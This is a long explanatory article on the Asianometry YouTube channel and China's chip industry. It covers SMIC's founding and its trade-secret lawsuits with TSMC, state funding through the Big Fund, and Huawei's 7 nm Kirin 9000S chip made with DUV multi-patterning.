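# Asianometry on China's chip industry and the export controls against it

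## Who makes Asianometry, and what a reader needs to know about making chips

Asianometry is a YouTube channel, with a newsletter and podcast, about the history of technology and business, mostly in Asia. One man makes it from Taiwan under the name Jon Y., though some outlets call him Jon Yu. He has made videos about zippers and Japanese whisky, but he is known mostly for those about semiconductors, and a recurring subject is China's attempt to build its own chip industry. China assembles much of the world's electronics but has long bought its best chips from abroad, and its government has spent heavily to change that. The United States, later joined by some allies, has restricted which chips and chipmaking machines Chinese companies may buy.

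Jon Y came to chips from outside engineering. In Asian Century Stocks' *10 Questions with Jon Y at Asianometry*, he said he had spent ten years doing unremarkable work in Silicon Valley, mostly in marketing and advertising, plus half a year trying to be a programmer, which went badly. He then applied for jobs in four Asian cities and took the best offer, which was in Taipei. He said in Stratechery's *An Interview with Jon Yu About YouTube and Making Semiconductors* (January 2025) that the channel began as travel clips for his mother. When he ran out of parks and statues to film, he moved on to history.

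Jon Y's earlier job in finance probably influenced the videos more than the marketing did. In *Jon Y (Asianometry) on Semiconductor Tech and U.S.-China Competition*, an interview for the podcast Manifold, he told its host, the physicist Steve Hsu, that he had started out writing research and valuation reports. The share-price targets bored him, but he liked the "initiation report", the long company history that an investment bank publishes when it begins to cover a stock, and he thought one of those would make a decent 20-minute video. A typical Asianometry episode still fits that description. He turned to chips because people in Taipei's cafés kept talking about TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading-edge chips.

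For years he did all this alongside a day job. In January 2025 he joined Stratechery Plus, a subscription bundle of newsletters and podcasts sold by the technology analyst Ben Thompson. Subscribers get transcripts and audio on the day a video comes out, and the videos remain free. He wrote in his announcement of the move, Asianometry's *An Interview with Stratechery; A New Start*, that the channel was officially his full-time job. Stratechery reported that he had over 768,000 subscribers and had made 31 videos on TSMC alone. By 2026 he had 957,000 subscribers, according to OutlierKit's *Asianometry YouTube channel analysis*, an automated analytics page. He had already spent a year turning Thompson's articles into videos, so the Stratechery interview is between colleagues and unlikely to be adversarial.

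### How he works

Jon Y researches his videos mostly by reading. In Hear This Idea's *Jon Y (Asianometry) on Problems And Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a podcast from August 2023, he was working on a video about superconductors and had just got through about 30 papers and three textbooks, much of it over one weekend. He lives next to a library, and he usually takes the biggest textbook on the shelf, tries the opening chapters, and swaps it for another if he can't follow it. Then he rewrites his notes until they form a word-for-word script. At the time of these interviews, he was releasing about two videos a week.

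In *Semis 101 with Asianometry and Fabricated Knowledge*, Jordan Schneider asked Jon Y how he learned the field. Jon Y said he starts with an article, then moves on to scientific papers and textbooks, and that terms start to make sense once he has met them often enough. He begins with history because he wanted to know how the technologies came about before he cared much about the technologies themselves. Doug O'Laughlin, who writes the chip newsletter Fabricated Knowledge and was also in the conversation, gave a better argument for starting with history. The earliest chips held so few transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing) that a person could follow the whole circuit, and today's chips developed from those as the transistors shrank.

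He also talks to engineers, though he rarely names them. In *@Asianometry & Dylan Patel* (October 2024), Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him together with Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Jon Y told them that a leading etching specialist had praised his grasp of lithography, while lithography specialists had told him he had done good work on packaging. He took this as a sign that each expert knows one narrow area deeply and that, in some ways, "nobody knows the whole stack". He included himself, and said he felt like a fraud next to Dylan Patel.

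YouTube pays by the view, and he is open about how that affects what he makes. He told Schneider he was proud of a history of Taiwan's 7-Eleven shops that he knew few people would watch, but that he can only indulge himself like that occasionally because he has bills to pay. He told Stratechery that naming a country still brings in viewers, as does digging into a subject nobody else has covered, but that Nvidia videos now do worse because everyone makes them. The hosts of Hear This Idea had noticed that many of his most popular videos explain why some country failed to achieve something. A viewer who learns industrial policy from his videos will see a lot of failures, partly because failures make good titles. That doesn't make any given video wrong, but it is worth remembering when the subject is whether China will fail too.

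His method works least well for mainland China. He told Schneider that mainland sources were "pretty iffy" and that the technical papers he had tried used a level of Chinese he had never seen before, though many companies there do write their slides in English. He told Hsu that you have to talk to someone inside a mainland project to learn its real state, and that he presumed many of these firms count as state secrets. An outsider can see large signs, such as a switch to home-grown technical standards, but gets lost following the daily news. His knowledge also has gaps in Taiwan, where he lives. He told Stratechery that TSMC plays all its suppliers off against each other except ASML and Applied Materials, then admitted that nobody had told him what made Applied Materials special.

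So his account is most trustworthy on company histories and published science, where he has read a great deal and others can check him. He relies on what people tell him for what a particular factory can make this year and at what cost.

### From silicon to chips

Most advanced chips involve two companies. A designer, such as Apple, Nvidia or Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon, works out the circuit. A foundry, such as TSMC or China's SMIC, manufactures the chip to order in a factory called a fab. Some companies do both. Samsung makes its own chips and other companies', and Intel made only its own for most of its history.

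Production starts with a wafer. The wafer maker melts silicon, dips a seed crystal into the melt, draws out a long single crystal and slices it into discs. The foundry then builds many copies of the same chip side by side on each disc and cuts them apart at the end into pieces called dies. Yield is the share of the dies on a wafer that work, and a foundry's survival depends on it. Jon Y told Hsu that a customer who gets three good dies from a wafer will take its business elsewhere.

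To get from a blank disc to working dies, the fab repeats a cycle:

- Deposition lays down a thin layer of material, for example an insulator or a metal.
- The fab coats that layer with photoresist, a liquid that reacts to light.
- Lithography projects the pattern for that layer from a plate, called a mask, onto the resist.
- Etching cuts the pattern into the layer underneath.

At some stages, an ion beam also embeds other elements in the silicon so that it carries current where the designer wants. Later layers hold the copper wiring that connects the transistors.

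Jon Y compares lithography to a printing press. One pass can print a hundred chips, he told Hear This Idea, which makes mass production possible. Lithography gets the most attention, and he thinks it gets rather too much, since etching and deposition have to work just as well.

Jon Y's estimates of the number of steps vary, which shows how uncertain such facts can be. He told Hsu that a 3-nanometre process has about 80 patterned layers at 15 to 20 steps each, or at least 1,200 steps. In the Stratechery interview, he said he had heard 700 or 800. Either way, small faults add up over so many steps, so each step has to succeed almost every time.

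The wavelength of the light limits how fine a line the machine can print. The deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines that matter here use light of 193 nanometres, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5. ASML, a Dutch company, has a monopoly on EUV machines, but Canon and Nikon of Japan compete with it in DUV. Jon Y stressed this distinction when Hear This Idea blurred it. China cannot buy EUV machines. A foundry can still print finer lines with DUV machines by patterning the same layer several times, but this raises costs and lowers yield.

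A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, which the industry labels in nanometres, such as 28 nm, 14 nm or 7 nm. The number used to refer to a real distance on the chip. Jon Y told Hear This Idea that this link broke when chipmakers redesigned the transistor, in effect turning it on its side, and he regards the number since then as a marketing term. A smaller number still means a newer generation, usually with more transistors in the same area, but two companies' 7 nm processes are not necessarily equally good.

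### Why the recipe is hard to get

Buying the machines is not enough. Jon Y likes to say that ASML sells ovens and TSMC cooks, and he gave Asian Century Stocks a case to go with the metaphor. Samsung was ahead of TSMC in adopting EUV, and TSMC then beat it from the 5 nm generation on. They had the same type of oven, so in his view the difference lay in the recipe and the cooks. (He has also used "recipe" for the customer's design. Here it means the foundry's own process: which steps, in what order, at what settings.)

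A foundry finds its recipe by experiment. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Jon Y described engineers changing one part of the process and checking whether the result is better. Each TSMC recipe takes years of this work and is "highly secret". Dylan Patel explained that it takes so long because every machine has its own settings, such as pressure, temperature and chemical mix, and engineers have to judge each change by yield, performance and power consumption all at once. They can't try every combination, so they rely on training in chemistry and physics and a lot of intuition.

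Jon Y told Stratechery that, as he understands it, yield problems tend to come from newly added steps or from steps that work badly together. Sometimes engineers cannot find the cause and have to backtrack. TSMC therefore extends what already works and drops additions that fail. A latecomer that starts at 7 nm has none of that trial and error to build on.

Some of this knowledge is easy to write down, such as a pressure setting that took months to find, which is a good reason to guard it. The rest has to be learned from people who have it. Jon Y told Dwarkesh Patel that he had once asked someone how America lost its skill in work such as etching, and was told that the craft passes from master to apprentice. He compared this to the Sith in *Star Wars*. One person who knows only etching teaches another, but over time the apprentices stopped coming in America and went to Taiwan, where masters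 at places like National Tsing Hua University still train them.

This is a weak explanation of American decline because it rests on one unnamed person, gives no dates or numbers, and leaves out money and customers. It is more convincing as a description of how the skill spreads. Chip Chatter's *My takes on Dwarkesh's chip questions*, an outside commentary on the episode, agrees that much of the intuition takes something like 30 years to develop. It also corrects Jon Y's description of the industry settling on its next step through talk and something like gossip, pointing to a formal set of planning documents, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. The general direction was therefore public, even when the details were not. Jon Y drew much the same distinction for Stratechery when he discussed IBM's method for copper wiring. He said the idea spread quickly through conferences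 and job changes, while each company kept its own details to itself.

Much of the know-how is held outside the foundry. Jon Y said in the same interview that managers in TSMC's lithography section depend on others, such as the equipment makers, to tell them how to use the machines, and that Japanese firms such as JSR mix a photoresist specially for each process. A foundry cut off from its suppliers therefore loses their advice along with their goods. A country that wants to catch up can hire people who already have the knowledge, which is how SMIC began, and it can keep buying machines that come with help. Both routes depend on foreigners, and a foreign government can try to block either one.

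Jon Y does not rule out China succeeding. He told Stratechery that the concepts are no secret and that, judging by the Chinese textbooks he has read, people there know them pretty well. The hard part is producing chips in volume at a cost buyers will accept. He expected SMIC to struggle against TSMC, but he told Asian Century Stocks he bet it could beat virtually everyone else "if allowed to". Hsu pressed him on whether a government that has lost access to foreign chips would care if its own made a profit. Jon Y granted that the knowledge has strategic value even at a loss. He also recalled that Americans had once argued over whether denying technology to the Soviet Union would hold it back or push it to develop its own, and he declined to say which policy was right for China.

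Three cases bear on that argument: SMIC's rise with the help of Taiwanese engineers and state money, the 7-nanometre chip it made for Huawei after the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC, and the American and allied controls on chips and the machines that make them. In each case China needed something foreigners had, and the question is how far withholding it can slow a state that is determined to catch up and willing to pay for it.

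## How SMIC was built: Taiwanese engineers, copied recipes and state money

SMIC, mainland China's largest foundry, started by hiring people who already knew how to run one. Its founder, Richard Chang, had spent two decades building fabs for the American chipmaker Texas Instruments, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's chip champion*. Jon Y said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that Chang ran a Taiwanese company, Worldwide Semiconductor, and sold it to TSMC. Chang worked at TSMC for eight or nine months, then left for Shanghai, partly because he was fervently religious and wanted to take his faith to China. His backers in Shanghai promised him plenty of money, and what Jon Y called a "whole conga line of Taiwanese" followed him.

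SMIC and Grace Semiconductor, another new foundry, attracted engineers partly by offering four to five times what Taiwanese firms paid, and the recruits brought along their teams and their former employers' technology. This account comes from TwinMind's *Should TSMC Have Built a Foundry on the Mainland?*, a machine-made summary of one of Jon Y's videos.

### Six months to volume production

Another of Jon Y's videos covers how quickly SMIC then started up and how TSMC responded. According to TwinMind's *When TSMC Sued SMIC and Won*, also a machine summary, SMIC finished its first fab building in June 2001 and took two months to install the equipment. Its 0.18-micron (180 nm) process was ready four months later. Volume production began in January 2002, about six months after SMIC started installing the equipment. Grace had announced 18 to 21 months for the same process.

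SMIC's *Form 20-F* for 2004, the annual report it filed with American regulators, supports the dates. It puts the start of construction in August 2000, pilot production in September 2001, SMIC's own approval of the 0.18-micron process in December 2001, and commercial production in January 2002. CERNET's news item *SMIC Kicks off Wafer Production* (2001) reports the ceremony that opened production on 25 September.

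SMIC made few wafers at first, starting at 500 a month, according to the summary. In 2002 it shipped about 82,000 wafers, which cost roughly twice as much to make as customers paid for them. In 2004 it shipped over 943,000 and made its first annual profit.

### What TSMC alleged, and what a jury found

TSMC sued SMIC in an American federal court in December 2003, and announced that SMIC had hired more than 100 of its employees and asked some of them for trade secrets (TSMC 2003). TwinMind's summary of the video gives more detail. TSMC had a chip analysed that SMIC had made for the American designer Broadcom, and concluded that SMIC had copied its process. People at SMIC allegedly code-named TSMC's recipes "BKM1", for "best known method one". Someone saw a TSMC manager photocopying piles of documents the weekend before he resigned. The documents came from a TSMC fab that made the same generation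 of chip as SMIC's first fab.

The most damaging item was an email in which an SMIC executive asked a TSMC manager to "pull out information" and listed the technologies he wanted. The summary wrongly calls the sender SMIC's chief executive, a job Chang held. But TSMC made the same allegation about an unnamed SMIC official in its 2003 announcement, so the email wasn't a later embellishment.

According to the summary, TSMC won an injunction in Taiwan against the poaching of its staff, though it had no force on the mainland, and a Taiwanese court found the manager who had received the email guilty of corporate espionage. The American suits ended without a ruling on the allegations because the two companies settled in January 2005. SMIC agreed to pay $175 million over six years, and each company licensed the other's patents until December 2010 (TSMC, 2005). *SMIC reaches settlement with TSMC*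 (Semiconductor Digest, 2005) gives the same instalments as the summary, $30 million a year for five years and then $25 million. TSMC promised not to sue over a list of past acts, but it gave SMIC no licence to use its trade secrets, which led to the second lawsuit.

The summary is less reliable on how the settlement affected SMIC. It gives a profit of $120 million for 2004 and a loss of $66 million for 2005. SMIC reported a 2004 profit of $89.7 million, and its *Form 20-F* for 2009 gives a 2005 loss of $115 million. The $66 million appears to be the loss for 2003. The settlement was also not the main cause of the swing from profit to loss. SMIC had spent $2 billion on plant and equipment in 2004, and its annual depreciation and amortisation charge rose by over $300 million in 2005, about ten times the instalment it owed TSMC.

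TSMC sued again in August 2006, in a California state court. It claimed that SMIC had broken the settlement and was still copying its documents "word for word", including typing errors. A year later the judge found that TSMC would probably win its claim for breach of contract, and that SMIC was probably still using TSMC's information in its 0.13-micron and smaller processes. But the judge did not order SMIC to stop. TSMC (2007) reported that the court worried about the harm a mistaken order could do to a much smaller company.

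According to LexisNexis' *TSMC v. SMIC*, a record of the trial, TSMC sought more than $1 billion from SMIC. In 2009 the jury found for TSMC on 61 of 65 trade secret claims, and the companies settled while the court was still hearing evidence on damages. TwinMind's summary wrongly says that the jury awarded $1 billion and that SMIC's products were permanently banned from the United States. These errors may come from the summary rather than from Jon Y.

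According to SMIC (2009), the company agreed to pay TSMC $200 million over four years and give it about 8% of SMIC's shares, plus warrants to raise that stake to about 10%. In return, SMIC no longer owed the last $40 million or so of their 2005 settlement. It had already paid $135 million of that settlement, according to TSMC (2009), so the two settlements cost it $335 million in cash. CNIPA's *Chip Makers Reach Another Court Settlement* reports that a Taipei stock trader valued the shares and warrants at another $90 million.

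Two of the terms contradict the summary. SMIC could go on using the disputed technology if it kept it confidential, so it faced no ban. TSMC got no board seat, had to vote with SMIC's board on nearly everything, and agreed to stay out of day-to-day business, so it did not gain "a say" in its rival's operations. According to Taiwan Today, TSMC said it might sell its SMIC shares and had taken them only to preserve the value of its trade secrets.

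Chang resigned as the case ended. China Daily (2009) linked his departure to the lawsuit and to two years of losses. SMIC in fact lost money every year from 2005 to 2009, almost $1.6 billion in all.

### Did copying hold SMIC back?

Going by the summary, Jon Y argues that copying sped SMIC up and then held it back for about a decade. Customers distrusted the company after a jury found that it had stolen technology. Its engineers had not worked out the copied recipes themselves, so they struggled to develop the next ones, and SMIC stayed a follower.

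The first half is likely but less certain than the verdict makes it look. The 2009 trial was mainly about 0.13-micron and smaller processes. The fast start in 2001 used the 0.18-micron process, and TSMC settled its American claims about that process in 2005 without a ruling. At least some of the speed also has an innocent explanation. Chang had been building fabs for twenty years, and he had hired a hundred people who had just been running the same process elsewhere. Even without any documents, they would have beaten Grace's schedule somewhat. It is hard to say how much the documents added.

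The second half has some support in SMIC's own reports. In its 2009 report, SMIC told investors that it depended on technology partners to advance its processes, as you would expect of a company that had bought or copied its technology. But SMIC was also short of money. Its capital spending fell from $2 billion in 2004 to $190 million in 2009, and a foundry that can't buy new machines falls behind however well its engineers understand the process. The lawsuit added to the shortage with a charge of nearly $270 million in 2009, but even without that charge SMIC would have lost over $600 million that year, in the middle of a global recession. The decade of lag is real, but copying is only one likely cause, and the lack of cash may well have been the bigger one.

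### Liang Mong-song

SMIC's second leap also began with someone from TSMC, Liang Mong-song. Business Next, a Taiwanese technology publisher, has printed the full text of Jon Y's video on Liang.

Liang took his doctorate at Berkeley, worked at the American chipmaker AMD, and joined TSMC's research department in 1992, when he was 40. He helped lead the work on copper wiring that put TSMC ahead of IBM in 2003. A few years later the head of research, Chiang Shang-yi, retired, and TSMC divided his job between two people. Liang thought he should be one of them, but TSMC chose a rival who got on better with colleagues and moved Liang to a small unit working on older technology, which he took as banishment. He resigned in February 2009.

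Liang had agreed not to work for a competitor for two years. In October 2010 he began teaching at a Korean university with close ties to Samsung, and in July 2011, two months after the agreement ran out, he joined Samsung with 10 to 20 TSMC engineers. Samsung had been working on a 20 nm process, but Liang had it go straight from 28 nm to 14 nm and switch to the FinFET, the upright transistor that was replacing the flat kind. Samsung reached 14 nm in 2015, ahead of TSMC, and won orders from Qualcomm and part of Apple's business.

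TSMC sued Liang and lost the first trial. On appeal, it presented evidence that he had given his university lectures on Samsung's campus to Samsung employees, and that he had been using a Samsung email address since 2009. It also showed that Samsung's chips, which had resembled IBM's, came to resemble TSMC's after that year. The appeal judge barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015, and Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld the ruling.

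Zhou Zixue, a former official in the ministry responsible for electronics, became SMIC's chairman in 2015 and wanted to return it to the leading edge. He recruited Chiang in 2016 and Liang in 2017. Liang agreed to join on the condition that he could choose a team of 200 engineers from Taiwan and South Korea, and SMIC's recruiters spent over a year in a hotel in Hsinchu, TSMC's home city, finding them. When Liang started, Lien and Shen reported in *Will Mong-song Liang face another trade secrets lawsuit?* that his task was to get SMIC producing FinFET chips.

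Jon Y credits Liang with raising the yield of SMIC's 28 nm process from 60% to over 80%. The process still failed commercially, because the Taiwanese foundry UMC had reached 98%. Liang then jumped to 14 nm, as he had at Samsung, and Jon Y puts the yield there at 95%. Foundries guard yield figures closely, so these are best read as industry reports. SMIC's 14 nm process went into production in 2019, two years after Liang arrived and four years after Samsung's.

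Jon Y gave a shorter, rougher version on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in which TSMC sues Liang "for stealing trade secrets", Samsung drops him, and he goes to SMIC. In the written text, the case is about his non-compete agreement, and he goes to SMIC only when his Samsung contract ends in 2017, well over a year after the court's ban expired. Jon Y also put Liang's age at about 78 on the podcast. He would have been about 72 by the written account, and 78 fits Chiang better. The outline is the same in both versions, but the written text is the better source for quoting Jon Y on Liang.

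He also claimed more broadly on the podcast that talent from Taiwan explains many of the accelerations in China's chip industry. This is well supported for SMIC. Many of the company's engineers and senior managers came from Taiwan, with TSMC the main recruiting target, according to the South China Morning Post's explainer. Yang Guang-lei, another of the people who built up TSMC's research, later sat on SMIC's board as an independent director, according to Herald Business. Liang threatened to resign in late 2020, when SMIC brought Chiang back as vice-chairman without consulting him, and the company raised his pay to $1.5 million and gave him a $3.3 million house. Chandler (2021), writing in *Fortune*, asked whether blocking technology sales to China could work while engineers could cross the Taiwan Strait for better pay.

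The "Taiwanese talent" behind SMIC was more than Liang alone. Jon Y opens the video by crediting Liang with pushing Samsung past TSMC almost single-handedly, but later writes that "teams - not people - ship chips". The second statement fits his own account better, because Liang refused to join SMIC without his 200 engineers, some of whom were Korean.

### The Big Fund and Tsinghua Unigroup

State money came later than the first engineers. Before it went public in 2004, SMIC had raised about $1.7 billion from what it described as venture capitalists and other strategic investors, and the share sale raised another $1 billion. Those investors could have included state-owned ones, and SMIC also listed tax breaks and favourable loans among the government incentives for its industry. But its accounts for those years show direct subsidy income only once, $5.9 million in 2001.

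That changed in 2014, when the government set up the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually known as the Big Fund. It buys shares in chip companies instead of handing out grants, and it has raised money in three phases:

| Phase | Year | Billion yuan |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2014 | 139 |
| Second | 2019 | 204 |
| Third | 2024 | 344 |

*Semiconductors*, an overview by the German China-research institute MERICS, gives a matching total of more than 686 billion yuan (about €87.5 billion). Local governments and private investors have added more. The Big Fund's holdings have included SMIC, the memory maker YMTC, and SMIC South, the subsidiary that runs SMIC's most advanced production.

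Asian Century Stocks asked Jon Y whether the $48 billion third phase of the Big Fund would let Chinese firms catch up. He was bullish on memory chips, where he thought China's flash storage technology was already leading the world, but more doubtful about foundries. He pointed out that TSMC would invest $30 billion that year and process over 10 million wafers, and said that "volume in semiconductors is everything". The third phase is the fund's largest and has to cover a whole industry over several years, but it equals only about a year and a half of TSMC's spending.

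Some of the money was also misused. In July 2022 the authorities announced an investigation into Lu Jun, who had run the firm that manages the fund, and later that month they detained Ding Wenwu, the fund's former president. The China Project's *Mayhem in China's semiconductor industry as 'chips madmen' are arrested* quotes a speech in which Ding said things were so good in chips that "anyone not making money is a fool". Chinese media speculated that the inquiries were connected to Zhao Weiguo and his company, Tsinghua Unigroup.

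Unigroup was the most ambitious attempt to buy a chip industry. Tsinghua University in Beijing owned a majority of it, and Zhao used to appear in public alongside President Xi Jinping, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Purges That Upended China's Semiconductor Industry* (2022). In 2015 Unigroup tried and failed to buy Micron, the American memory maker, for $23 billion. It kept buying and investing until 2019, mostly on credit, though a new fab can take many years to pay for itself. According to Caixin's *Rescuing China's Would-Be Chipmaking Champion* (2021), Unigroup could not bring in income fast enough.

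Tsinghua Unigroup began missing bond payments in late 2020. The South China Morning Post's *China's would-be chip darling Tsinghua Unigroup bedevilled by debt and bad bets* lists seven troubled bonds, worth about $3.6 billion. The Star's *Tsinghua Unigroup seeks white knight for massive bailout* (2021) reports that one of the company's banks took it to bankruptcy court in July 2021, when it owed more than 200 billion yuan. Its debt was about as large as the second phase of the Big Fund.

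In May 2025 a court in Jilin province gave Zhao a death sentence with a two-year reprieve. It convicted him of embezzlement, illegally steering profits to friends and relatives, and harming a listed company (Qin, 2025, *Former Tsinghua Unigroup Chairman Zhao Weiguo Receives Suspended Death Sentence*). Unigroup survives under new owners with more modest plans (Xiao, *Zhao Weiguo gets suspended death sentence*). YMTC, which makes the flash memory that Jon Y admires, was a Unigroup project partly funded by the Big Fund.

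The spending continued after the scandals. The third and biggest phase came two years after the arrests, and SMIC South received more capital in December 2025. According to MERICS, Huawei has quietly become the central force in the state's effort to make its own chips, a role Unigroup once hoped to fill.

### Money or people?

Grace is the closest thing to a controlled comparison with SMIC. It started in the same year, one of its founders was the son of China's then leader Jiang Zemin, and it too could pay several times the Taiwanese wage. Yet it planned to take three times as long to reach production. SMIC differed in having Chang, who had done this many times before, and TSMC's documents.

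Other cases suggest the opposite. Chang's Taiwanese team was at SMIC throughout its bad years but could not keep up once the company stopped buying equipment. Chiang, who had led research at TSMC during its rise, left SMIC after his first stint to run Hongxin, a new foundry in Wuhan. Hongxin ran out of money and never made a commercial chip.

Skilled engineers and state money also both contributed to SMIC's recovery, so their effects are hard to separate. The Big Fund had been investing for three years when Liang arrived, and his 14 nm process needed a new production line that SMIC's own profits could not have paid for. Skilled engineers seem to explain how quickly SMIC advanced when it did advance, and state money explains how it kept competing despite its higher costs. China has had more trouble finding the engineers than the money, since it could finance another Big Fund itself but had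 to recruit Liang from Samsung. Jon Y said on the podcast that TSMC has since made hiring its engineers less useful to rivals by dividing up the work so that each engineer knows less of the whole.

Jon Y's account of Liang's career shows that machines mattered too, although he ended the video by saying: "It is not about the million dollar EUV machines. It's the people." Liang and Chiang tried to use their connections to buy an EUV machine from ASML, but the American government blocked the sale. Jon Y thought 7 nm was the last generation that SMIC could reach without one. SMIC's engineers have since gone a step beyond 7 nm with DUV machines, in the process that makes Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip. But in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), TechInsights expects poor yields on the much larger dies that AI data centres need.

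## Huawei's return and SMIC's 7-nanometre chip

Huawei makes phones, telecoms equipment and AI processors, and its subsidiary HiSilicon designs the chips for them, including the Kirin phone chips. TSMC manufactured the best of these designs until 2020. Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers, the only one on its first EUV process and, with Apple, among the first on its 5 nm process, according to Ahmad and Wagner (2026) in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, a report from Dylan Patel's firm SemiAnalysis. Then an American rule blocked foundries that use American technology from supplying Huawei with advanced chips, according to PhoneArena's *China's largest foundry raises alarm with production of basic 7nm SoCs*.

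Huawei fell back on phone chips from Qualcomm, but it could buy only 4G versions while its rivals were selling 5G phones. It had been the world's second-largest phone maker in 2019, but by 2023 it was tenth, according to Hutcheson in *Huawei Strikes Back*.

### The mining chip and the Mate 60 Pro

The first sign that SMIC might be able to replace TSMC came from a bitcoin-mining machine. In 2022 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found 7 nm features in a chip that SMIC had made for a company called MinerVa. SMIC had not announced a 7 nm process. SemiAnalysis' *China's SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs* said that MinerVa dated production to July 2021 and, based on the first images, called the process a close copy of TSMC's. TechInsights also saw similarities. According to eeNews Europe, it estimated that SMIC had gone from 14 nm to 7 nm in two years, compared with three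 for TSMC and five for Samsung.

A mining chip is an easy first product, though. This one measured only 19.3 square millimetres, and TechInsights thought mining was less sensitive than other uses to process variation. In *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, written for TechInsights, Abt expected SMIC's capacity to be very limited. The market research firm TrendForce reported that SMIC itself had indicated that the process, N+1, was not equivalent to 7 nm.

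In late August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro. Quartz reported that the company did not reveal the phone's processor or connection speed. TechInsights had one in its Ottawa laboratory within a week and found a new HiSilicon chip inside, the Kirin 9000S. To identify the process generation, TechInsights measured the spacing of the transistors and of the lowest layers of wiring. The features were finer than those of SMIC's 14 nm process and coarser than those of a 5 nm process, and other marks on the die pointed to SMIC. TechInsights concluded that the chip was made with N+2, SMIC's second 7 nm-class process. The die was only 2% larger than that of the Kirin 9000, which TSMC had made for Huawei at 5 nm.

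Opinions differed on how good the chip was. TrendForce put it two to three years behind the coming flagships from Qualcomm and MediaTek. *What does Kirin 9000S tell us about the future* (2023), a post on the discussion forum The Motte that recommends Asianometry's overview, reports that the phone scored 50 to 60% as well as the latest iPhone on benchmarks and drew twice the power. Dylan Patel was more favourable a year later, rating Huawei's newest phone as equal to a year-old Qualcomm one. Nearly all the Mate 60 Pro's parts came from Chinese firms. The exception was memory from the Korean company SK Hynix, which ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, hoped was only old stock.

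### Reaching 7 nm without EUV

The phone surprised many people because they believed that 7 nm required EUV machines. As James, in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*, pointed out, TSMC and Intel had both made 7 nm products without them. The difficulty comes from a formula for the finest line a lithography machine can print:

R = k1 × λ / NA

R is the width of the line, assuming the gaps are as wide as the lines. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. DUV machines for advanced chips keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer ("immersion"), which raises NA to 1.35. The factor k1 covers everything else, such as the photoresist and the mask design. It cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure, and 0.28 is about as low as a factory can manage. Engineers usually quote the pitch, which is the distance from the centre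 of one line to the centre of the next and equals twice R.

| | DUV immersion | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Wavelength (λ) | 193 nm | 13.5 nm |
| Numerical aperture (NA) | 1.35 | 0.33 |
| λ / NA | 143 nm | 41 nm |
| R, with k1 = 0.28 | 40 nm | 11.5 nm |
| Finest pitch | 80 nm | 23 nm |

EUV light has a wavelength 14 times shorter than DUV light, but it prints lines only three and a half times finer. This is because EUV machines have to use mirrors instead of lenses, and the mirrors gather a narrower cone of light. Factories also stay some way above 23 nm, because so few photons land on each spot that random variation spoils the finest lines. The DUV figure is more realistic. On a recent SMIC chip, Ahmad and Wagner measured 80 to 82 nm in the wiring layers that chipmakers usually make at the limit of a single DUV exposure.

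The tightest wires in SMIC's N+2 process are about 40 nm apart, or half of what a DUV machine can print. SMIC most likely got there by self-aligned double patterning, according to TechPowerUp, a hardware news site. It works like this:

1. The lithography machine prints a row of temporary lines 80 nm apart.
2. The fab coats them with a thin film, which covers their sides as well as their tops.
3. Etching strips the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it standing on the sides.
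4. The fab removes the temporary lines. Each one leaves two thin walls behind, so the walls are 40 nm apart.
5. Etching transfers the pattern of the walls into the layer underneath, and further exposures cut the resulting lines to length.

Quadruple patterning halves the pitch again by treating the walls as the new temporary lines and repeating the coating. With DUV, it can reach a pitch of about 20 nm, according to SemiWiki, a site for chip engineers.

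An EUV machine could print the 40 nm lines in one exposure. The DUV route needs extra rounds of deposition and etching, plus cutting masks that must line up with the earlier pattern to within a few nanometres. Each wafer therefore spends longer in the fab, so the fab produces fewer of them, and James also expected lower yields. The extra cost is unknown. SemiAnalysis, which had not seen SMIC's accounts, estimated in 2023 that a 5 nm process without EUV would cost only about 20% more than one with it. The Motte post quotes that figure but suggests 50% or more is likelier, also without access to the accounts.

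### What extra steps do to yield

On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Jon Y explained the low yields by saying that a process with 1,000 steps, each of which goes right 98 or 99% of the time, still ends up with a 40% yield.

The calculation is far off. The chances multiply, so 1,000 steps at 99% each give a yield of 0.99 to the power 1,000, which is about 0.004%, or one working die in 23,000. To get a 40% yield, each step has to succeed about 99.91% of the time. His numbers do work for layers, since the 80 or so patterned layers of a 3 nm process, at 99% each, would give a 45% yield.

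His point that small losses compound still holds after the correction, and it explains why multi-patterning, which adds steps, lowers yield. Suppose a foundry has a 40% yield from a process with 1,000 steps. If it adds 200 equally reliable steps, its yield drops to 33%. To get back to 40%, it has to cut the failure rate of every step by a sixth.

Jon Y's calculation also leaves out die size. Defects are scattered across the wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one, and in the simplest model yield falls exponentially with area. SemiAnalysis thought that perhaps more than half of the Kirin 9000S dies worked, according to the Motte post, whose author had doubts. If exactly half did, the same defect density would leave 88% of the small mining chips working, but only about 0.5% of dies as large as Nvidia's H100 AI processor, at 814 square millimetres. Real AI chips do better because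 designers include spare circuits and switch off the broken ones. Still, making a small chip was weak evidence that SMIC could make a much larger one, whether the step was from mining chips to phone chips or from phone chips to large AI chips.

A 50% yield would be enough for phones. Each wafer holds about 600 Kirin 9000S dies, and SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to reach 30,000 wafers a month. At that yield, SMIC would produce about nine million working chips a month.

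### Jon Y on why Huawei succeeds

Huawei's success puzzles Jon Y, who kept asking Dylan Patel to explain it on the podcast. "Everything they touch, they seem to succeed in," he said. Patel first credited the army, since he regards Huawei as part of it. Jon Y replied that people generally see the company that way, but asked how this fitted with the army's own blunders. Patel also assumed that espionage had helped, citing hacks of ASML and the presence of Cisco code in early Huawei routers, though he thought Huawei's engineers were very good as well.

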